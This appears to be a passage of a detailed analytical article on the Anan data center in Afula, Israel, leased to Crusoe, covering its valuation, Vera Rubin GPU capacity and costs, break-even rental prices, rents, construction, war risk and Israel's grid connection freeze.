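
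### Paying for future megawatts

In November 2025 Anan had no capacity in operation. It planned 32 megawatts at Tzora and 64 in Afula, and was believed to be buying land for projects totaling 300 megawatts. Its $306 million valuation came to about $3.2 million for each of the 96 megawatts planned at the two sites. That is much less than a megawatt costs to build, which is reasonable because Anan had land and a loan but no known customer.

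By April, Anan had leased out 40 megawatts. The $1 billion estimate works out to $25 million per leased megawatt, about three times the estimated cost of building a megawatt in Afula. The estimate makes sense only if Anan can also fill the other 92 megawatts it was planning at Afula and Tzora, or build more elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Anan's projects would reach over 500 megawatts thanks to "several binding agreements" with foreign AI investors and companies, but named none of them. Megawatts with no known site, tenant or grid connection should add very little to a valuation, and there is no way to tell how much they added to this one.

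The second lease to Crusoe made the June valuation of $1.6 billion easier to defend. Globes reported the extra 40 megawatts five days after Gilad's article, so Leumi Partners may well have known about them. With 80 megawatts leased, the valuation comes to $20 million per megawatt. That is still more than twice the estimated building cost, so Leumi Partners was also counting on growth.

The extension also made Anan more dependent on Crusoe, which has leased all 80 megawatts for which Anan has a publicly known tenant. Since November 2025, the risk to an investor has changed from Anan finding no tenant to Crusoe struggling to pay or leaving when the lease ends. Anan could probably replace Crusoe while power is scarce, but it would have to keep repaying its lenders until it did. Tzora's security customers would give Anan a second source of income, though even at full size that site would have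 less than half the capacity Crusoe has leased.

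## What would 40 megawatts hold, and what would it cost over ten years?

The $3 billion estimate for Crusoe's spending in Afula is based on four numbers that Globes published in April 2026: 12,000 Nvidia processors, at least $1.75 billion to buy them, about $60 million a year in rent and about $70 million a year in electricity. Most of these anonymous estimates can be checked against chip specifications and other Israeli leases.

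### Adding up ten years

Ten years of rent and electricity come to $1.3 billion. With the processors, the total is $3.05 billion, of which the processors make up 57%, electricity 23% and rent 20%.

That sum leaves out staff, repairs, insurance and interest. If Crusoe borrowed the whole $1.75 billion and repaid it in equal installments over five years, it would pay about $380 million in interest at 7%, or about $560 million at 10%.

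The sum also assumes that Crusoe buys processors once and uses them for ten years, which is optimistic. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) spread the cost of such chips over four years. They call that conservative and write that most cloud companies use five or six. If Crusoe replaced all 12,000 processors after five years at the same price, its ten-year total would rise to $4.8 billion, and processors would make up almost three quarters of it.

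### Do 12,000 processors fit?

Forty megawatts divided among 12,000 processors is about 3.3 kilowatts each. The April article doesn't include the generation of chips Crusoe will install. In June, Globes reported that Crusoe had promised to bring at least 45,000 Vera Rubin processors to its Israeli sites. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, pairs Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) with Rubin GPUs.

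Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product is the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so 12,000 GPUs would fill about 167 racks. A Rubin GPU draws up to 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts depending on its power setting, according to Chu and colleagues. With its CPUs, network switches and other parts, the whole rack needs about 190 kilowatts on the lower setting and 230 on the higher one, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, according to Hashrate Index, a data service for the computing industry.

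If Crusoe can use all 40 megawatts for computers, it can power about 15,100 GPUs on the lower setting or 12,500 on the higher one. If the 40 megawatts must also run the cooling, and cooling adds 10% to the computers' consumption, the numbers fall to about 13,800 and 11,400. The estimate of 12,000 is therefore realistic for Vera Rubin, though a little low if Crusoe chooses the lower setting.

The April estimate would make much less sense for Blackwell. A rack of 72 late-model Blackwell GPUs needs about 140 kilowatts, according to *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing. Crusoe could fit more than 20,000 of those GPUs into 40 megawatts. Whoever made the estimate was probably already thinking of Vera Rubin.

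The June figures of 45,000 processors in about 150 megawatts also work out to 300 per megawatt. Such an exact match suggests that both estimates came from the same rule of thumb, in which case neither confirms the other.

Software could fit more GPUs into the same 40 megawatts. Engineers usually reserve enough electricity for every rack to run at maximum power at once, which rarely happens. Nvidia sells a system, MaxLPS, that moves unused power between racks, and projects that it can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same supply. Nvidia's product page lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site with MaxLPS, which would mean 16,000 in Crusoe's space. Without the 40% gain, the space would hold about 11,400, close to the Globes estimate.

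Nvidia gains from selling those extra chips, and its projection is a best case. The number of GPUs that fit also depends on what they are used for. Nvidia writes that a site may have to install fewer racks if it starts out mainly training models, because training keeps power use high, and can add more as it shifts to running finished models. If Crusoe filled Afula with 16,000 GPUs, the extra 4,000 would cost nearly $600 million at the April price.

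### What $146,000 per processor buys

The April estimate comes to about $146,000 per processor. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The price of a full rack is a better comparison, because Crusoe can't use a bare chip.

Morgan Stanley estimates the price of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at $7.8 million, or about $108,000 per GPU. Roughly a quarter of that is for memory, which has risen steeply in price. The trade newspaper DigiTimes puts the rack price at up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The investment bank Bernstein has the highest estimate, $9.1 million or about $126,000 per GPU, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

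At those prices, 167 racks would cost between $1.3 billion and $1.52 billion. The April estimate of $1.75 billion is $230 million to $450 million higher, and the difference could cover the network between the racks, storage and installation. Crusoe may also pay more per rack than Amazon or Microsoft, which order far more of them. So the estimate is believable as the price of a working supercomputer, though Globes describes it as the cost of the processors alone.

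A comparison with Texas suggests the estimate is somewhat high. By Epoch AI's figures, Microsoft's expansion in Abilene will cost about $38 million per megawatt of computing. In Afula, the processors alone would cost about $44 million per megawatt. Microsoft's site is much larger, and memory has become more expensive, but those differences may not explain the whole gap.

However, Globes reported more recently, in November, that Nvidia would supply 200,000 processors to four companies in Israel, in deals worth $25 billion to $30 billion and totaling 450 to 500 megawatts. That is $125,000 to $150,000 per processor, which fits the Afula estimate. But the article's breakdown suggests that the 200,000 include tens of thousands of CPUs. Counting only the roughly 150,000 Blackwell and Rubin processors gives $167,000 to $200,000 and 3.0 to 3.3 kilowatts each.

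The price of a second set of GPUs is harder to guess, but because the power supply is fixed, the price per megawatt gives an estimate. Wing reports August 2026 purchase orders of about $5 million per Blackwell rack, or $36 million per megawatt. At Morgan Stanley's price, a Vera Rubin rack costs $34 million to $41 million per megawatt, depending on the power setting. The price per GPU rose by more than half from one generation to the next, but the price per megawatt hardly changed. If that continues, Crusoe would again pay about $1.75 billion to refill its space in Afula.

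Crusoe might not need to do so after five years, because old chips keep earning money while computing is scarce. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and in August 2026 Crusoe still listed it at $4.50 an hour, according to a price comparison by its competitor Runpod. That is well above the $2 to $3 an hour that Sacra lists for Crusoe's cloud.

But in a building with limited power, an old chip also takes up electricity that a better one could use. Nvidia claims, based on tests with a single AI model, that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as early Blackwell racks. Even a fraction of that improvement in later generations could justify replacing chips that still work.

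### The rent compared with other Israeli leases

Rent of $60 million a year for 40 megawatts is $1.5 million per megawatt a year, or $125 per kilowatt a month, which is how the industry usually quotes rents. The landlord Mega Or and its subsidiary Mega DC have disclosed enough about their contracts for a comparison. CTech reported the figures for Google and Nebius.

| Tenant | Capacity | Landlord's yearly income | Per kW a month |
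|---|---|---|---|
| Google, two sites | 19 MW | about $35 million in revenue | $153 |
| Crusoe, Afula | 40 MW | $60 million in rent (press estimate) | $125 |
| Nebius, Modi'in | 8 MW | about $11 million after running costs | $115 |
| Crusoe, two Mega DC sites | 67.6 MW | $85 million in revenue | $105 |
| Nebius, two sites | 80 MW | about $95 million after running costs | $99 |

The Google and Modi'in amounts are converted from shekels at CTech's rate of about 3.16 to the dollar. The two Nebius rows show net operating income, which is what the landlord keeps after paying to run the building, so Nebius's actual rent must be higher.

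The Afula estimate falls in the middle. It is about 19% above what Crusoe will pay Mega DC, which could mean that Anan got a better price, that its rent includes more services, or that the estimate is too high. Israeli rents seem high next to Nscale's $2 billion lease in Texas, which comes to $71 per kilowatt a month, though that landlord may provide less of the equipment.

### Is $70 million a year too much for electricity?

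If the whole site draws 40 megawatts around the clock, $70 million a year implies a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or NIS 0.60 at roughly three shekels to the dollar. That price is unlikely. Israeli households have paid a little over NIS 0.50 before tax in recent years, and factories with a high-voltage connection pay less because they don't use the local low-voltage network.

The estimate makes more sense if the 40 megawatts cover only the computers. If cooling adds 30%, the price falls to $154 per megawatt-hour, or about NIS 0.46 per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for a large customer. Engineers call this a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3, meaning that the whole data center uses 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers alone.

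But 1.3 may be too high for new equipment. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin's is lower because its racks can be cooled with liquid at up to 45°C. Outside air can cool liquid that warm even on most summer days in the Jezreel Valley, so chillers would be needed much less than with older machines. Nvidia still recommends chillers for very hot weather, and its 1.1 is a manufacturer's figure, not a measurement from a site like Afula.

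With a PUE of 1.1 and a price of $154 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a fully loaded site would cost about $59 million a year, or about $47 million if its computers drew 80% of their maximum on average. The published $70 million looks like a cautious upper estimate, and the actual electricity cost over ten years could be $100 million to $200 million lower. That would not change the total much, because processors make up most of it.

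### How long would the building take to pay for itself?

The market estimate of $850 million for building in Afula comes to about $8.5 million per megawatt. Most comparable Israeli projects cost more.

| Project | Construction cost | Capacity | Cost per MW | Years of income to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afula (market estimate) | $850 million | about 100 MW | $8.5 million | 5.7 |
| Haifa, for Crusoe | $90 million | 10 MW | $9.0 million | see below |
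| Idan HaNegev, for Crusoe | $700 million | 57.6 MW | $12.2 million | see below |
| Two sites for Nebius | $880 million | 80 MW | $11.0 million | 9.3 |

Mega DC expects $85 million a year from Haifa and Idan HaNegev together, so their combined cost of $790 million would also take 9.3 years to earn back. For Afula, the calculation assumes that every megawatt earns $1.5 million a year, the same rate as Crusoe's first 40.

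Anan would recover its money more than three years sooner than Mega DC, because its estimated costs are lower and its estimated rent is higher. Both estimates come from unnamed sources, while Mega DC reports its own figures. The Haifa project shows that $9 million per megawatt is possible, but it is small. The price of land can't explain the difference in cost, because Melul paid about NIS 80 million for the original lot, well under $1 million per megawatt.

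One possible explanation is that the two companies count megawatts differently. If Afula's 100 megawatts include cooling and Mega DC's do not, a PUE of 1.3 would leave 77 megawatts for computers in Afula. The cost would then be $11 million per megawatt of computing, the same as for Nebius.

These payback periods ignore interest. Crusoe's first 40 megawatts would cost $340 million at the estimated price. If Anan borrowed that at 7%, it would need about seven and a half years of rent to repay the loan, not counting the cost of running the building. At $11 million per megawatt, it would need almost eleven years of rent, so a ten-year lease would end before the loan was repaid.

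Mega Or accepted a longer wait to recover its construction cost. Its contract with Nebius runs for five years, with an option to extend, and five years of income would cover only 54% of that cost. Mega Or is betting that Nebius will stay or that another tenant will want the building.

### What must Crusoe charge per hour?

Crusoe's costs in Afula translate into a minimum price for renting out one GPU for one hour. The calculation takes the yearly cost of the processors, adds rent and electricity, and divides by the hours that customers pay for:

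price per hour = (yearly processor payment + $60 million + $70 million) ÷ (12,000 × 8,760 × utilization)

Utilization is the share of hours that Crusoe rents out. The yearly processor payment repays $1.75 billion with interest over the life of the chips. For a cost of capital *r* and a life of *n* years, it equals $1.75 billion × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

With a five-year life, 80% utilization and a 10% cost of capital, the processor payment is about $462 million a year. Crusoe's total costs are then $592 million a year for 84 million paid hours, so it breaks even at $7.04 an hour. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

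| Assumptions | Break-even price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Five years, 80% utilization, 10% cost of capital | $7.04 |
| Chips last six years | $6.32 |
| Chips last four years | $8.11 |
| Cost of capital of 7% | $6.62 |
| Cost of capital of 15% | $7.75 |
| 60% utilization | $9.38 |
| Processors cost $1.3 billion | $5.62 |
| Four years, 60% utilization, 15% cost of capital | $11.78 |

The table leaves out staff, repairs and other running costs. Each $10 million a year in these costs would add about 12 cents to the first row.

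Idle machines hurt Crusoe's finances the most. Its on-demand customers pay by the hour or second with no minimum commitment, so they can leave at any time. Long contracts make it much easier to keep the machines in use.

The cost of capital could vary widely too. Rike and Buchanan (2026) write in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt, thanks to customers with top credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. For Afula, financing at 15% instead of 7% would cost about $95 million more a year, which is more than the rent.

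Electricity matters less to the break-even price than the ten-year total suggests. It accounts for 12% of the price in the first row, and halving its cost would lower that price by only 42 cents. The processors account for 78% once interest and a five-year chip life are included.

### Would current prices cover it?

Vera Rubin has no established market price yet, and Crusoe quotes even its Blackwell prices only on request. The closest comparison is the B200, a Blackwell GPU. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices on 28 November of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. In early December, the index company Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 and SemiAnalysis at $6.62, according to Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

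Two of those three B200 prices are well above $7.04, and the third is slightly below it. A Rubin GPU should also earn more than a B200. Chu and colleagues calculate that, compared with the GPU in early Blackwell racks, it does about 3.5 times as much of the low-precision arithmetic that AI models increasingly use, though only 1.6 times as much at higher precision. At late-2026 prices, Crusoe could make money in Afula if it kept the machines busy.

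The site's revenue will depend on rental prices in 2027 and later, however, and these prices move quickly. By Ornn's measure, the B200 had cost $6.38 only three months earlier. Parekh (2026), who sees a possible glut, reports in *AI* that SpaceX recently cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). But the index companies that Sizov cites had seen little sign of falling demand, and Ornn described a recent dip in on-demand prices as a one-off.

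Customers' income may also limit what they can pay. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions during the year. Since GPU rents rose, tokens presumably became cheaper. A company that sells tokens can afford more expensive chips only if those chips produce enough additional tokens to make up for the lower price. Vera Rubin may do that at first, but each new generation will put the same price pressure on the chips in Afula.

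Crusoe would have little reason to switch off its machines if prices fell. Once it has bought the processors and signed the lease, running one GPU for another hour costs only about 67 cents in electricity. At a price of $3 an hour, Crusoe would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year on its investment, but it would lose more by leaving the machines idle. Other GPU owners face the same choice, so in a glut prices could stay far below $7 for a long time.

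## Why Afula, and what is being built there?

Maor Melul, an Afula native, bought the land for the data center about five years before the lease. He paid about NIS 80 million, far less than the cost of the machines Crusoe will install there. The lot is on the outskirts of Afula and measures 25 dunams (about six acres). Melul told Globes that people had insisted nobody could build a data center there.

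### A lot near a power line

Melul gives two reasons for the purchase. An overhead power line ran close to the lot, and he had heard that Tralight, a project of the insurance group Menora Mivtachim, would produce about 300 megawatts in the nearby Ta'anakim area.

The power line is a better reason to build in Afula than Tralight's power plant. A data center needs a high-voltage connection, and a short one is cheaper and needs fewer permits. A power plant feeds the grid, and nobody has reported a private cable or supply contract between Tralight's plant and Anan. Tralight also appears to be the solar developer usually spelled Teralight, and solar panels produce nothing at night, when Crusoe's processors will still be running. The project may have helped mainly by bringing new grid equipment to the area.

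Melul may also be giving himself a little too much credit for foresight. He says that when he bought the land, people were talking to him about projects of "four, maybe eight megawatts", which need a nearby high-voltage line much less. The case for the project was different in May 2021, when Globes' *Consortium to build underground data center in Afula* stressed that Google and Amazon had just won an Israeli government cloud tender and that there was hardly any land for data centers.

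According to the same article, Melul's group bought the lot with other partners about six months earlier, after working for three years to have it rezoned for a data center. Rezoning would have removed much of the planning risk, which helps explain a price of NIS 3.2 million per dunam on the edge of a small city.

Land in the valley has not become much more expensive since then. In September 2026 the developer Nadav Balila paid NIS 83 million, or about NIS 3.7 million per dunam, for 22 dunams in the Alon Tavor industrial zone, also in the Jezreel Valley. He plans a 50-megawatt data center there but had not yet applied for a grid connection, according to Globes' *Nadav Balila buys land for data center at Alon Tavor* (2026). In Hadera, where a high-voltage line and a substation give access to about 340 megawatts, Mega DC paid NIS 1 billion for 180 dunams, or NIS 5.6 million per dunam. Melul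 bought before both of them. Buyers seem to pay extra for power more than for location.

### From 4 megawatts to 100

The planned size of the project has changed several times.

| When | Planned size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At the purchase, about 2020 | 4 to 8 MW | Melul, in 2026 |
| Some time later | 32 MW | Melul, in 2026 |
| About 2024 | 64 MVA | Europe Israel |
| November 2025 | 64 MW | Globes |
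| April 2026 | 80 MW, up from 40 | Globes |
| April 2026 | 100 MW | Anan |
| April 2026 | 200 to 300 MW | Melul |

The first and last rows are the least reliable. Melul may have meant all of Anan's projects when he mentioned 200 to 300 megawatts, since Globes had reported in November that Anan was buying land elsewhere for another 300. The 32 megawatts he cited also matches the size of the Tzora project.

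The figures of 40 and 64 probably describe the same building. The 64 comes from the grid connection, which Europe Israel says the electric company has approved. Grid companies allot connections in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and at the usual power factor of 0.95, 64 MVA is about 61 megawatts. Some of that power has to run the cooling. At Tzora's planned ratio of 10 megawatts for servers to 6 for everything else, a 64-megawatt supply would leave exactly 40 megawatts for servers.

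If that is right, Crusoe's April lease covers the whole original project, and its 40 megawatts are for computers alone. That would also fit the estimated electricity bill, which looked too high unless cooling used power beyond the 40 megawatts.

If the second 40 megawatts that Globes reported in June are also in Afula, Crusoe now has 80 of the 100 megawatts planned there. The 64 MVA grid connection that Europe Israel describes can't run 80 megawatts of computers, even without cooling, so Anan would need a bigger one. The Electricity Authority, the Israeli regulator, suspended new approvals in July 2026, and Anan has not said whether it got a bigger connection before then.

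### 25 dunams or 200?

Globes also wrote in April that Anan aims to build the 100 megawatts in a "200-dunam complex", eight times the size of the lot Melul bought. It doesn't explain the difference.

The building would fit on the original 25-dunam lot. Data Center Map lists 30,000 square meters on four floors, which would cover about 30% of the lot. Globes gives about 40,000 square meters, which would cover 40% if that figure is total floor area. Fitting the transformers, generators and cooling plant as well would be harder, because 100 megawatts on the lot is 4 megawatts per dunam, about twice the density Mega DC plans in Hadera.

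Anan may well have added some land, but probably not 175 dunams. At the prices paid in the valley, 175 dunams would have cost NIS 560 million to NIS 650 million, around three times what BGA's 20% stake in the company would have cost. Nobody has reported such a purchase. The 200 dunams may be the wider industrial area around the lot, or land that Anan hopes to develop later.

### The building

In 2021 the partners hired Spector Amisar Architects to plan an underground data center. Globes now describes the Afula site as an above-ground building for commercial customers. Data Center Map calls it underground but also lists one floor below ground and three above. The "underground" label is probably left over from the old plan. One basement with three floors above it fits most other published descriptions.

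Reported floor areas vary, even within one source. Europe Israel gives both 20,000 and 25,700 square meters, and mentions two data centers alongside the larger figure. Baxtel's *Anan*, another directory entry, lists 10,000 square meters of white space, the part of a data center that holds the racks.

If the 40 megawatts are for servers, Europe Israel's figure of 6,400 cabinets means about 6 kilowatts each, which suits ordinary cloud servers. A Vera Rubin rack needs 190 to 230 kilowatts, and Crusoe's 12,000 processors would fill only about 167 racks. Anan therefore designed the building for a different kind of tenant and must have changed the plans since, or still has to. Crusoe will have plenty of floor space, but its racks need liquid-cooling pipes and much thicker power cables.

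The cooling system that Data Center Map describes also seems to belong to the earlier design. It has two complete sets of water-cooled chillers, so one set can fail without stopping the site, and air handlers with one spare. Air handlers blow cold air past the servers, which isn't enough for a Vera Rubin rack. The directory lists a target PUE of 1.3, compared with the 1.1 that Nvidia gives for Vera Rubin.

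The directory lists two power supply systems, each able to carry the whole load, and a design to Tier III and Tier IV standards. These are reliability classes from the Uptime Institute, an American certification body. In a Tier III data center, technicians can service any part without switching off the computers, and a Tier IV one also keeps running through any single equipment failure. Europe Israel mentions only Tier III. Neither source reports that the Uptime Institute has certified the design.

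Anan told The Jerusalem Post that the site would have backup generators, but did not say how many. With a PUE of 1.3, Crusoe's first 40 megawatts would need 52 megawatts of backup. Large diesel generators supply 2 to 3 megawatts each, so that would take roughly 20, which together would burn about 13,000 liters of fuel an hour at full load.

### When will it open?

The project is years behind its original schedule, which had construction starting in 2021. Europe Israel later moved the start to the first quarter of 2025, when plans and permits were in "advanced stages". In November 2025 Globes reported excavation at Tzora but mentioned none in Afula.

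The Jerusalem Post reported in April 2026 that work was continuing around the clock, but the article reads like promotion and doesn't specify whether crews were digging foundations or installing chillers. Anan has not published a building permit, a contractor's name, a completion percentage or an opening date, and no later account of the work seems to exist.

Baxtel gives 2027 as the "year planned", the only year anyone has given for the site. Mega DC's schedule for Crusoe suggests this is possible. Mega DC signed in June 2026 and promised half of its 57.6 megawatts near Rahat in the last quarter of 2027 and the rest in the following quarter, about 16 to 21 months after signing. If Anan took as long from the end of April, Crusoe's first 40 megawatts would be ready between autumn 2027 and early 2028. Anan had a head start on the building, but it has a record of missing its dates and has never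 finished a data center.

The second 40 megawatts will probably come later. The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs*, from November 2026, forecasts that the Israeli projects of Crusoe and three other companies will come online through 2030. That range is too broad to give a date for Afula, but it allows for delays past mid-2028, when Globes' June forecast would require all 80 megawatts.

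### Taxes, noise and heat

Neither the municipality nor Afula's residents appear to have commented publicly on the data center. Its local effects can only be estimated.

The city would gain property tax. Israeli municipalities charge it by floor area, so Afula would collect no more if Crusoe put more computing into the same rooms. Afula Municipality's *צו ארנונה לשנת 2022*, its tax order for 2022, counts every floor, including rooms for power equipment, whether or not the property is in use. The bill goes to the occupier, so Anan and Crusoe may have agreed how to split it. For a building of 30,000 to 40,000 square meters, each NIS 100 of tax per square meter would bring the city NIS 3 million to NIS 4 million a year, about 2% of the rent Globes estimates Anan would collect.

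Nobody has published how many jobs the project will create. Construction needs many workers for a couple of years, but a finished data center employs few people for its size, mostly technicians and guards.

Noise is the most likely source of complaints. Cooling equipment runs day and night, and operators test their diesel generators regularly even if the grid never fails. Data centers elsewhere in Israel have annoyed people living near them, according to an older Globes article, *Coping with Israel's server farm boom*. How much people in Afula will hear depends on the distance to the nearest homes, which isn't public, and on how well Anan muffles the machines.

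The site will also give off a lot of heat. In a July 2026 column for the Israeli news site Ynet, Adi Wolfson, a professor who writes about the environment, described new research on how waste heat from data centers warms surrounding areas and may affect public health. Eighty megawatts spread over a square kilometer is 80 watts per square meter, about a third of the average sunlight there over a year. Wind would carry much of that heat away, so the actual warming could be small, but it is worth measuring because the valley has hot summers.

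### Missiles and drones

The speaker who remarked in Globes on signing during the war with Iran, most likely Yariv, explained that Crusoe's American managers trusted the Israeli team to choose the right partners. The March drone strike on Amazon's site in the Gulf showed that the danger to data centers was real. In June the Hebrew news site Ynet listed missiles and drones as a serious security concern for Israel's data center boom.

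Crusoe may have decided that the risk was worth taking. If there were a 1% chance each year of losing all $1.75 billion of processors, the expected loss would be $17.5 million a year. That is about 21 cents for each hour of GPU time Crusoe sells, on top of a break-even price of around $7. At 5% a year, it would be about a dollar an hour. Nobody has published an estimate of the real probability, and these averages don't show how much a company would lose at once if it lost the whole site.

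Anan's Tzora data center is better protected than the one in Afula, which is mostly above ground. Data Center Map's *Anan Tzora Data Center* lists two floors below ground and one above. Other Israeli data centers have even more protection. Oracle's in Jerusalem has four floors 50 meters underground, beneath five levels of parking and a 17-story building, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Calcalist's *Inside Israel's hidden server boom* describes servers in reinforced basements under a shopping complex in Kfar Saba.

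Anan could still put the most expensive equipment in the Afula building's single basement and leave the offices and storage upstairs, though it hasn't announced any such plan. If the basement is as large as the other floors, it has about 7,500 square meters, and 167 racks need perhaps a tenth of that, even with aisles.

Depth protects the servers, but the equipment that removes their heat stands outside or on the roof. A drone that destroyed the cooling plant would force Crusoe to shut down within minutes. Transformers and the overhead line are exposed too. Duplicate power and cooling systems help only if Anan keeps them far enough apart that one explosion can't destroy both. The guards, biometric locks and cameras that Data Center Map describes protect against intruders but not missiles.

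Secrecy offers the site little protection. Data Center Map has stopped showing addresses in parts of the Middle East because of the regional situation, but paying subscribers can still get them. Europe Israel's own website gives the site's location as the south of Afula, and a building this size is easy to find on satellite images.

Ordinary commercial insurance usually excludes war damage, but Israel has a state fund that compensates owners for direct war damage to property. It is unclear how the fund would treat nearly $2 billion of chips owned by a foreign company. Even full compensation wouldn't speed up delivery of new processors if Nvidia had a waiting list, or bring back customers who had moved elsewhere. The lease presumably settles whether Crusoe would owe rent while Anan rebuilt, but those terms aren't public.

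A second site makes it easy to back up data, but replacing lost computing capacity is harder. Copying a customer's files to another city is cheap, and a company that is training a model can save its progress regularly and resume elsewhere if enough processors are free. But keeping 12,000 spare processors idle would roughly double the cost. Crusoe's Haifa site will have just 10 megawatts and is only about 35 kilometers from Afula. The one near Rahat is bigger and farther from Lebanon, but still within range of Iran's missiles. Crusoe's data centers in Iceland and Norway are much safer and could take over some of the work for customers who don't need their data to stay in Israel.

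## Can Israel's grid supply the site, and who pays for it?

Forty megawatts is less than half a percent of Israel's average electricity load, so the grid could easily supply Crusoe's first lease if nobody else wanted a connection. But by July 2026 developers had applied for connections totaling about three times the country's average load, and the Electricity Authority stopped approving applications.

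### How a data center gets connected

A developer applies to Noga, the government company that manages the grid. Noga's engineers check whether the lines and power stations can carry the extra load, and if they can, Noga commits to a connection. The Israel Electric Corporation, the state-owned utility, builds the lines.

Until the summer of 2026 an application cost nothing. Noga processed developers' plans in order of arrival without checking whether the applicant had money or had ever built a data center, according to Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026). Noga also could not turn a customer down or limit the size of the connection, according to the Electricity Authority's explanation of its first draft rules, which Greenpeace Israel quoted in its August comments on them.

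Tenants usually want to see an explicit connection permit before they sign a lease, according to Globes' *Regulator makes future of server farms in Israel uncertain*. A place in this queue could therefore be valuable even to a developer whose land is still empty. Industry sources told Globes that Mega DC and SDS applied for so much because they assumed Noga would approve only a few of their requests. The Authority also found duplicate applications for the same developer or customer.

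In February 2026 the cabinet approved a measure to make AI data centers easier to build, All Israel News reported in *Israeli government announces new plan to promote AI, energy development*. A proposed amendment to the planning law would also let some of them use the faster approval track for national infrastructure. They would still need a grid connection, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Optimizing Energy Consumption in Data Centers*.

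### From 8,000 to 27,000 megawatts

In June 2026 the Electricity Authority published new rules meant to keep out applicants without real development plans and to favor regions outside central Israel. Developers hurried to apply before the rules took effect. Applications had totaled 8,000 megawatts, and within six weeks Globes counted another 19,000.

The commonly cited total of 27,000 megawatts is probably in the wrong unit. IsraelInfo, a Russian-language Israeli news site, gives it as 27,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or about 25,700 megawatts. Noga's list of applications supports this. Ynet News' *AI boom drives 100 data center bids across Israel* quotes requests from the list for 1,111, 222 and 66.67 units, labeled as megawatts. Dividing 1,000, 200 and 60 megawatts by a cautious power factor of 0.9 gives those same numbers in MVA.

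In either unit, the total is far more than the system can supply. Israel's average load is about 9,000 megawatts and its record peak is about 17,000, according to IsraelInfo. Many of the projects would never have been built, but Noga had no good way to tell which.

Uzi Zrahia, Noga's vice president for planning and development, told Globes that the company had forecast 1,000 megawatts of data centers but had already approved more than 1,500, about the output of three conventional power stations. He said those approvals used up the system's capacity until 2035. The Electricity Authority put the approved amount at three to four times what the Nagel committee had recommended.

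Data centers will account for 10% of Israel's electricity consumption early in the next decade if developers use everything Noga has promised them, according to the Authority's statement in Globes' *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits* (2026). Drawn continuously, 1,500 megawatts would be about 17% of today's average load. The Authority must therefore expect total consumption to grow and data centers to draw well below their maximum. For example, data centers drawing two-thirds of 1,500 megawatts would account for 10% of an average load of 10,000 megawatts.

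### The connection freeze and the draft rules

On 20 July 2026 the Authority ordered Noga to stop processing connection applications for 140 days, until 7 December. The freeze covers data centers of 8 megawatts or more, CTech reported. The Authority said it wanted to avoid turning down every developer.

Developers disagreed about the decision. Some told Globes that the regulator didn't understand the market, while one welcomed the chance to clear out competitors who had obtained approvals "on the basis of mere promises". In *More data centers, same grid*, Levy accepts tougher screening but argues that a blanket halt delays mature projects along with speculative ones. Levy proposes flexible connections and on-site power so that developers can build without waiting years for every grid upgrade. This argument best fits projects like Anan's expansion in Afula, which has a tenant.

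The Authority's board settled the main limits in October, and the full draft came out for public comment on the 25th of that month. It would work roughly as follows:

- New data centers share a quota of 1,000 MVA, with another 300 MVA reserved for computing that serves Israel's own needs.
- No site gets more than 200 MVA.
- The developer provides a financial guarantee of NIS 2 million per MVA when applying, which comes to NIS 400 million for the largest permitted site.
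- The grid can disconnect data centers in periods of extreme load.

Developers may also build their own renewable generation and storage, but that would not move them up the queue, according to the Hebrew edition of Globes. The rules would apply to sites above 8 megawatts.

None of this is final. The comment period closed on 1 December 2026, and on 5 December IsraelInfo reported a proposal to extend the freeze if the Authority had not approved the rules by the 7th. Even after approval, developers will have to wait for permits. NEWSru.co.il, another Russian-language news site, wrote in October that the first ones were at least several months away.

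The quota of 1,000 MVA is about 4% of the applications, according to *Only 4% of applications will be approved* (Eretz, 2026, in Hebrew). Five sites of the maximum size would use all of it. Yet together with the 1,500 megawatts already approved, the new capacity would exceed the 2,000 megawatts that the Israel AI National Directorate, a new body in the Prime Minister's Office, considers enough for the country. Data centers could then use up to 20% of Israel's electricity in seven years, which is in line with the Authority's earlier estimate of 10% for a little over half as much capacity.

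The guarantee should discourage speculators more than it hurts serious builders. At NIS 2 million per MVA, it equals only about 6% of the cost of building a megawatt, even at the low Afula estimate, but a developer with 20 speculative applications would need 20 guarantees. In September, Globes expected developers to get the guarantee back with their building permit, after a year or two. NEWSru.co.il later described it as security for meeting the construction schedule, which could tie the money up for longer.

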